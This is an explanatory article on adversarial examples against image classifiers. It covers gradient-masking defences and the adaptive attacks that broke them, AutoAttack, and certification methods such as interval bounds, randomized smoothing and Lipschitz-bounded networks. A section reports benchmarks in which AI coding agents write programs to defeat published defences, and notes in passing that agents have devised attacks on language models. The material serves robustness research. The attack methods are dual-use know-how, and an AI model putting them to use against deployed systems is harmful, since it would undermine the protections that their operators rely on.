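Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so the gradient at 118 is zero and PGD leaves the value unchanged. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise 118 to 126, which rounds to 128. The classifier then receives a change of 16, twice the budget, so for this value the rounding makes the attack stronger.

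An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For rounding, this function could return its input unchanged, since a rounded value is close to the original. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it usually still points in a direction that helps the attacker.

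Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness at test time. One such defence resizes each image by a random amount and adds a random border. A gradient computed for one size and border may be wrong for the next, so an attack that relies on a single random draw is unreliable. The attacker can instead average the gradients over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation, and find a perturbation that works for most of them.

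Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, like a very deep network. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor at every stage. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left, and if each doubles it, it becomes too large to use. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the loop, or search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, which removes the need to differentiate through it.

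Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to attackers with full access to the model, but none had a certificate. Seven had obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the attack limits specified in each defence's paper. The table gives accuracy under attack for four of the six completely broken defences.

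| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A model that combined this encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under the new attack, compared with roughly 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a stronger one.

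"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing as a defence, dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over samples of those choices. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the model ten times out of ten, accuracy fell to zero.

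The new attacks did not refute the claims made for the remaining two defences, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it. This is good evidence for adversarial training, since the same people had just broken seven other defences. It is not proof, because an attack nobody has tried could still succeed.

Obfuscated gradients often leave signs in a defence's test results. An attacker with full access to a model can do everything an outsider can, so attacks made on a substitute model should never work better than attacks on the real one. But for thermometer encoding with adversarial training, images transferred from a substitute model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the defenders' full-access attack left it at 80%. Other signs are that a single-step attack works better than one with many steps, that allowing larger changes to the image doesn't help the attacker, or that random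 guesses succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change, when the attacker could replace the whole image. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not reveal every case.

### Cleaning the input first

Several of the broken defences try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. The input transformations in the table include cropping, JPEG compression and rebuilding a picture from small patches of clean photographs. PixelDefend searches near the input for an image with a higher probability under a generative model. Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partly broken, replaces the input with the closest image its generator can produce.

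Cleaning the input is appealing because a defender can add a cleaner to an existing classifier without retraining it. But the cleaner and the classifier together are another classifier, and an attacker can look for inputs that fool the combination. Because a good cleaner barely alters an ordinary picture, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and compute gradients as if the cleaner returned its input unchanged.

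Athalye and colleagues found that Defense-GAN's generator can itself produce images that resemble the original digit but fool the classifier. A perfect cleaner would leave such images unchanged, and accuracy would drop to zero. The real cleaner is imprecise and alters many of them, so the attack succeeded only 45% of the time. The defence's remaining accuracy therefore came largely from this imprecision.

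More recent cleaners use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds random noise to the input, ideally enough to drown out the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. The randomness and the very long computation both make it hard for an attacker to obtain a correct gradient.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu re-evaluated these defences in *DiffBreak* (2025) and found two faults in earlier tests. Some tests had computed the gradients incorrectly. The tests had also cleaned each adversarial image only once, although the cleaning is random and a real attacker can often submit the same image again. If an image gets through 30% of the time, for example, ten attempts give it a 97% chance of getting through at least once. The apparent robustness collapsed when the team corrected both faults. Cleaning several copies and taking a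 majority vote restored some of it, but the team then designed an attack that defeated the vote too.

### When adaptive tests are too weak

By 2020, most researchers had accepted that they should attack their own defences adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested adaptively, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the reported figure. Most were no more robust than the undefended or adversarially trained model they started from.

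The techniques needed to break these defences already existed. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to theirs. Others had built complicated attacks around a loss that did not measure success properly. For example, a defence might combine a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attacker could add a score for fooling the classifier to a score for evading the detector, then maximise the total. The total could be very high for an image that easily evades the detector but is still classified correctly. A better optimiser would not help, because the image with the highest total may not be a successful attack.

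For detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often found it simpler to make the attack image imitate a real one. For instance, they changed a picture of a dog until its features at an inner layer of the network matched those of an unaltered picture from another class, such as a ship. The classifier then labels the dog a ship, and the detector receives features like those of an ordinary photograph.

They generally tried the simplest attack first and added complications only when it failed. If a defence had several parts, they looked for the one or two that mattered. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the exact gradient is a poor guide to the wider trend. For functions like this, estimating a direction from the model's outputs can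 work better than backpropagation.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give the failure rate of defences in general. They reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they did not choose the thirteen for being easy to break. All but one of the defence teams replied, and all those who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them.

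### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a separate attack for every defence takes time, and the results depend on the attacker's skill. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack as a fixed alternative that users don't have to tune.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a ratio of differences between class scores. That ratio stays the same if a defence multiplies all the scores by 100, as distillation does. The third attack searches for the smallest change to the image that moves it into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters randomly placed square blocks of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

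An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 40%. An attacker can choose whichever method works on a given image, so 40% is the more accurate measure of robustness.

RobustBench, which tests defences with AutoAttack, excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that use randomness when they classify an image, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input. These categories closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradient. Croce and colleagues excluded them because a fixed set of attacks cannot measure them reliably, so a defence's exclusion doesn't show whether it is weak. Diffusion purification uses randomness, so it doesn't qualify.

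These rules make the rankings more trustworthy, but adaptive attacks are still needed. The leading MeanSparse model qualifies even though its filter blocks part of the gradient, and its creators had to run additional attacks to support their claim. Because the test is fixed, defenders can also adjust a design until the four attacks fail without making the model more stable. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

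### AI agents as attackers

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) have since tested that conclusion with AI agents. Their benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, gives a language model a defence's code and requires it to write a program that breaks the defence. They started with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to the arXiv preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000 on adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose defences.

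The team then selected by hand 211 papers with public code and sufficiently different methods. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours' work, usually because it needed obsolete software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 simplified defences from a Google self-study course, which rewrites published methods as clean, short exercises.

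The agent must produce altered versions of 1,000 images within a standard budget, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The later conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports these shares of defences broken:

| Attacker | Teaching exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
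| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two individual models did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences as the other model. Most of this difference would not have appeared in a test with only clean exercises.

In the first version of the paper, one agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of 51 research implementations to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. Thus 29 of the agent's 40 failures came before it had a usable gradient. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Much of the gap therefore reflects trouble with old and untidy software, although the agent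 also failed to recognise obfuscated gradients.

An agent could not get a perfect score if some of the defences work, and the collection includes several forms of adversarial training. The benchmark's TRADES model, for instance, fell from 85.4% clean accuracy to 57.2% under the best agent's attack, which is still well above the threshold for a break. But a defence that the agents failed to break is not necessarily robust. They left one purification defence from 2021 at essentially its clean accuracy, as an attack that changed nothing would have done.

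These scores are also old. In March 2026 the project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, and they now handle the kind of software problems that stopped the 2025 agents much better. *Claudini* reports that agents have devised new attacks on language models, with success rates of up to 80% where existing methods stayed below 50%. Attacking a language model is a different task from breaking an image defence, but the result makes it harder to argue that adaptive attacks will always need a human designer.

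## Certificates that no small perturbation can change the answer

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network and a handwritten 8. PGD ran for 200 steps from each of ten starting points without changing the network's answer. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a 2.

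A certificate is a distance, r, computed for one input, together with a proof that no change smaller than r alters the model's answer on that input. The proof covers every attack within that distance, including those nobody has invented yet. Most of the certificates below measure distance with the ℓ2 norm, with colour values on a 0-to-1 scale.

Certified robust accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a model still labels 550 of 1,000 images correctly under an attack limited to ε, and 400 of those are certified at ε, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

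Brau and colleagues give the example of a network trained with aggressive data augmentation, which may be hard to fool but provides no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify even when it isn't robust, because the distance from an input to the decision boundary is the score divided by the ℓ2 length of the weights. The cat picture in the first section had a score of 0.8 and the weights have a length of 0.55, so its certificate is about 1.44. If the score were 0.08, the certificate would be just as exact but only 0.14, and a tiny change to the picture could make the classifier label it a dog.

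### Interval bounds

Deep networks have no such formula. A program can in principle check every perturbation within the budget, but Brau and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for common networks, so exact checking is too slow for large ones. Faster methods sometimes fail to certify an input on which the model is robust, but they never certify one on which it isn't.

Interval bound propagation is among the simplest certification methods. It starts with the range each input value can take. For example, a colour value of 0.5 that may change by up to 0.1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The method then works out the range of every value in each successive layer, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the true class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the allowed input ranges can alter the answer. The calculation takes about as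 much computation as running the network twice.

The ranges become wider than necessary because the method ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose two units both copy the colour value above, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the method gives it a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, and in an ordinary network the final ranges are often too wide to certify anything.

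Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the ranges narrow. They added a loss computed from the worst-case scores and raised ε gradually from zero. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they could verify correct answers on 32.0% of test images, up from 21.8% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they could verify only 6.1%, even with a budget of 1/255. These results are from 2018, when robustness was much harder to prove than to observe. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' network had 45.8% accuracy under attack with the same CIFAR-10 budget.

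### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image, so it doesn't require analysing the network's layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

1. Make many copies of the image, and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
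2. Classify each copy with an ordinary network, known as the base classifier.
3. Return the class that comes up most often.
4. From the counts, compute a lower bound, pA, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class, and an upper bound, pB, on the probability of any other class.
5. Compute the radius:

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28, and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker could reach that radius by changing one colour value by 163 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about three steps each.

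The formula assumes the worst possible base classifier. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. The base classifier is known only to put 90% of the original cloud in class A. Cohen and colleagues proved that the perturbation does the most damage when the boundary of class A is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation. With 90% of the cloud on one side, such a boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.64 when σ = 0.5. If the attacker moves the cloud by 0.4, at least 68% of it is still in class A. At 0.64 the share could fall to half, and class A could lose its majority.

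They also proved that nobody can derive a larger radius from these probabilities alone. Because the proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, masking its gradients cannot inflate the certified radius.

But the base classifier has to recognise very noisy images. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius in the example. Networks trained only on clean images usually fail at this, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images. As an alternative, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying each copy. This differs from the diffusion-based defences that adaptive attacks broke, because a poor denoiser reduces the certified radius without invalidating the certificate.

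A larger σ allows larger radii to be certified but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly and had 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. A classifier with σ = 1 labelled only 44% of unaltered images correctly but had 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.

### Why smoothing is probabilistic and slow

Nobody can compute the exact probability that a deep network gives a class under noise, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower bound on pA. They set pB to 1 − pA. An unlucky sample can make the lower bound too high, but they limited the probability of this to 0.1% per image. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that we should therefore expect some wrong certificates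 in a test set of thousands. With 10,000 images, there could be up to ten on average.

Certifying a large radius also requires many noisy copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 2.5σ at this confidence level, and 100,000 copies about 3.8σ. On 2019 hardware, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds.

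A prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the method abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote towards a tie. The system then often returns no answer, even though the image may still be within its certified radius, where the outcome of the ideal vote would not change.

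### Lipschitz-bounded networks

In a Lipschitz-bounded network, moving the input by a distance d moves the list of scores by at most L × d, where L is a known constant. To find L, designers calculate a bound of this kind for each layer and multiply them together. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the bound is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, have a bound of 1.

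The certificate then follows from the margin, the difference between the highest score and the second highest:

r = margin / (√2 · L)

The √2 is there because the top score can fall while its rival rises. If the list of scores moves by a distance of 1, each of the two can change by 0.71, which closes a gap of 1.41. With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is therefore about 0.71. Computing it takes one run of the network and no sampling.

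Brau and colleagues explain why this doesn't work well for ordinary networks. Every network made of standard layers, apart from attention layers, has a finite L, but multiplying the layer bounds usually overestimates it badly, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Ten layers that can each double a vector's length give a bound of 1,024, and a margin of 10 would then certify a radius of only 0.007.

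Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a bound of 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Some methods add a penalty to the training loss that pushes each matrix towards being orthogonal, while others construct the matrix from free parameters so that it is always orthogonal.

Training must also produce large margins, but a large margin is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. On one CIFAR-10 image that Brau and colleagues examined, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, yet a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. On the same image, a Lipschitz-bounded network was certified against any perturbation smaller than about 0.24.

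Attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. Some researchers have built versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This excludes the design used in many of the strongest current image models, although smoothing can still certify them.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

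Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz-bounded networks to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Their network replaces convolutions with a step that shifts some features to neighbouring positions, which preserves length exactly. The optimiser updates the orthogonal matrices directly and keeps them close to orthogonal throughout training. The table gives results for the largest network they report on each test set.

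| Test set | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

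The CIFAR networks also trained on synthetic images. The two ImageNet rows are separate networks, each trained for its own radius.

The 81.7% for CIFAR-10 is higher than the 75.3% robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained model, but it applies to a much smaller perturbation budget. Its ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is about 0.14, while the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budget allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about twelve times as long.

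At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' network has 22.4% certified accuracy, a large improvement on the 14.2% of the best earlier Lipschitz-bounded network in their comparison. Smoothing had already done better in 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reported 37% certified and 57% clean accuracy on a sample of 500 images. Hu and colleagues' method is faster than smoothing and has no sampling error. It may also have more room to improve, since making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% on a 400-class subset of ImageNet.

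A mathematical proof also doesn't guarantee that the program computing the certificate is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found errors in earlier programs that an attacker could exploit. In one of their demonstrations, described by Brau and colleagues, a program certified 98.42% of handwritten test digits at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance.

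Some programs estimate a layer's stretch factor with power iteration, a repeated multiplication that approaches the true value from below. Stopping early makes L too small, so the certified radius is too large. If the true L is 1 and the program uses 0.9, a margin of 1 gives a radius of 0.79 instead of 0.71. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification.

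LipNeXt doesn't use power iteration, but it trains with 16-bit numbers and approximates some of its matrix updates, correcting the accumulated error once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues caution that whether its bound holds therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

### A faster form of smoothing without the guarantee

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to remove the main computational burdens of smoothing, which are the thousands of noisy copies and the training on noisy images. They run the network once on the original image, assume that its internal features change linearly with the noise, and approximate the resulting spread of scores with a Gaussian distribution. A second approximation turns this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities.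 They then draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes little compute, and count how often each class has the highest probability. They use the count to calculate pA, which they put into Cohen and colleagues' formula.

In the reported results for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rises from 0.8% with ordinary smoothing to 81.1%, and the time per image falls from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds.

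However, the formula requires a lower bound on how often the real network gives the top class under noise. Lin and colleagues' bound allows for sampling error in the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network. They prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian approximation when the spread of scores is small, but the proof doesn't cover the error from treating the network as linear. They don't reduce the radius to account for either error, so the method gives an estimate of robustness, not a certificate.

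The paper's results suggest that the estimate can be far off. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a pA of at least 84%. The method therefore implies that, on 81.1% of test images, the network labels at least 84% of noisy copies correctly. Ordinary smoothing, which runs the network on real noisy copies, could certify a correct majority on only 8.4% of images, even at a radius of zero. If both figures describe the same network, as the experimental set-up indicates, the approximation is wrong on most images.

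### What a certificate means for security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the way researchers present even valid certificates. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same. It doesn't show that the answer is correct, or that nobody has tampered with the input. An attacker who changes a picture of a dog until the model confidently classifies it as an aeroplane may produce an image with a large certified distance for "aeroplane".

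Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. Under smoothing with σ = 0.5, every image would have a certified radius of 0.34, and the user would learn nothing about the image from it.

The problem also arises with more realistic classifiers. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) reports that large changes to images can produce adversarial examples with "spoofed" certificates. The original images' certificates remain valid because the altered images lie outside their radii. But a user who sees only the altered image and its certificate has no warning that the answer is wrong.

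Researchers measure certified robust accuracy on labelled images and count only correct answers. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score only 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, however large its certificates were. LipNeXt's score on ImageNet describes a real security property, because on 22.4% of test images the network gave the right answer and no change of length up to 1 could have altered it.

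The reply works for comparing models but helps less once a model is in use, because the images it receives have no labels. Suppose a model certifies 60 of 100 test images and labels 55 of those 60 correctly. Its certified accuracy is 55%, but a user cannot tell whether a particular certified answer is correct. The test result also applies only if the images in use resemble the test images and attackers' changes stay within the radius. Cullen and colleagues note that rotating or shifting a picture is unlikely to keep it within the radius.

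They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. This goes too far. If an image has a certificate of 0.6 and an attacker has changed it by less than 0.6, the original image is also within the certified distance, so the model would have given it the same answer. The user therefore knows that no attack smaller than 0.6 changed the answer. The user still doesn't know whether the answer was right, or whether the attacker made a larger change.

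Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, since anyone who sees the radius knows not to search inside it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other precautions. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it has happened, and they accept that partial protection is still an improvement.

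Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) partly address the problem of unlabelled images in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. If an attacker changes the model's answer with a perturbation no longer than ε, the altered image must lie within ε of the decision boundary, so its margin must be small. A detector that rejects every image with a margin below a threshold set by L and ε therefore catches every successful attack within that limit. On a CIFAR-10 network with a known Lipschitz constant, the detection is fully certified.

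The detector also rejects unaltered images with small margins. For standard networks, nobody knows a useful value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately around each image. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack tested within the budget, but only 62% to 82% of these rejections were proven. At ε = 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%. On an ImageNet transformer with ε = 0.1, the false rejection rate was only 3.6%, but that budget is too small to turn even one white pixel black, and a sticker covers many pixels.

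## What robustness to small perturbations costs and leaves out

Defences against small perturbations have limitations even when the attacker can only edit pixels. Robust models make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary models. Their robust accuracy may never reach 100%, because some perturbations within the budget change what a picture shows. An attacker can also make changes that the budget doesn't cover, such as rotating the picture or shifting its colours.

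### Accuracy on unaltered images

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy, but they rarely say how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. Bunzel looked for this figure for 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. For 90 of them, the comparison uses the same architecture. For another 94, nobody had published a figure for the exact network, so the comparison uses a related one, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of the larger WideResNet-70-16. The other two models had no match. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average.

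| Test set and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the average robust model misclassifies about one unaltered image in eight, compared with about one in twenty for its ordinary counterpart.

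The 17.5-point gap for CIFAR-100 is probably too large. The most robust model there has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That baseline must therefore be 95.34%, the same figure Bunzel gives for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 baselines seem to include a CIFAR-10 figure by mistake, so the 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more believable, although it is based on only ten models.

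These averages also include old models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The best ordinary model had 91.0%. Under the small ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, the most robust model has 95.5% clean accuracy, slightly more than the model it is matched with, but that model is a smaller network.

### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

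*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One input equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other inputs is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted slightly towards the correct class.

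Suppose there are 10,000 faint clues, each with a lean of 0.03. When a classifier averages them, the noise mostly cancels, and the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every input by 0.06 can reverse all the leans, so that the average is right about 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that clue is robust, but it is right only 95% of the time even without an attack.

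Combining the clues more cleverly doesn't help. After the attack, an example with a correct strong clue has the same statistics as an unaltered example from the other class with a wrong strong clue. Those unaltered examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It must therefore mislabel at least four fifths of the attacked examples that look the same, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. With 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and the two can be equal only when clean accuracy falls to 95%. More training data would not change these limits, because they follow from the task.

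Photographs may not force a choice between accuracy and robustness, since people recognise objects accurately and faint perturbations rarely mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues respond that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle clues that people ignore. A model that has to give up those clues would lose accuracy, even if a classifier could be both accurate and robust.

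Their experiments also suggest that more data alone doesn't remove the accuracy cost of adversarial training. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, but ordinary training overtook it as they added images.

However, part of the loss in clean accuracy can come from having too little data. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) cites a proof that fitting adversarial examples can raise clean error in small samples, even when the labels contain no noise and the perturbations never change the true class. The paper also lists remedies that other researchers have proposed, including training on large sets of unlabelled images, blending training images, and using a different ε for each image.

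Results on CIFAR-10 support the more optimistic view. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error is the share that it gets right until an attack changes the answer. The natural error fell from 12.7% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to 6.4% for the best 2024 model, and the boundary error fell from 41.5% to 18.3%. Better methods and more data reduced both, which means that much of the early loss of accuracy was avoidable, but nobody has shown how much of the remaining loss can be avoided.

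### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling laws to estimate how far more computation could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. One version of the formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the adversarial loss, N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of training images. The constants A, B, α and β are fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E does not. The quality of the synthetic images affects both B and E.

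The team fitted the formula to 40 training runs on their best synthetic images, covering eight network sizes and five amounts of data. They then fitted the effect of image quality on three other sets of images, checked the predictions on two sets they had left out, and converted the losses into accuracies. Even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality, the predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

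The formula predicted the left-out results well, but the ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the data. Training the team's best model took somewhat more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the team estimates that reaching human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The fit also covers only one family of networks and one training recipe, so a different method could have a higher ceiling.

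### Perturbations that change what the image shows

An unfair test could also cause a ceiling on robust accuracy. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is usually too small to notice, but CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and an attack on a robust model may have to change the object's visible shape to succeed.

To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model, which had 73.71% robust accuracy. Three members of the team correctly classified about 64% of the attacked versions on average, and GPT-4 correctly classified 44%. If people would correctly classify every image that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

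An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, for instance because a picture of a horse had come to look like another animal. The benchmark counts the model's answer as an error, although it reasonably describes the altered picture. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

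This is good evidence that some of the test images are invalid, but weak evidence for the exact number. Three people from the research team are a small and unusual sample. The originals were also hard, since the three misread more than one in ten before any attack. The attack was designed to fool the model, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them.

The match between the human result and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Either way, a ceiling near 90% doesn't explain why the best models still reach only about 75%. People can recognise most of the images that fool these models.

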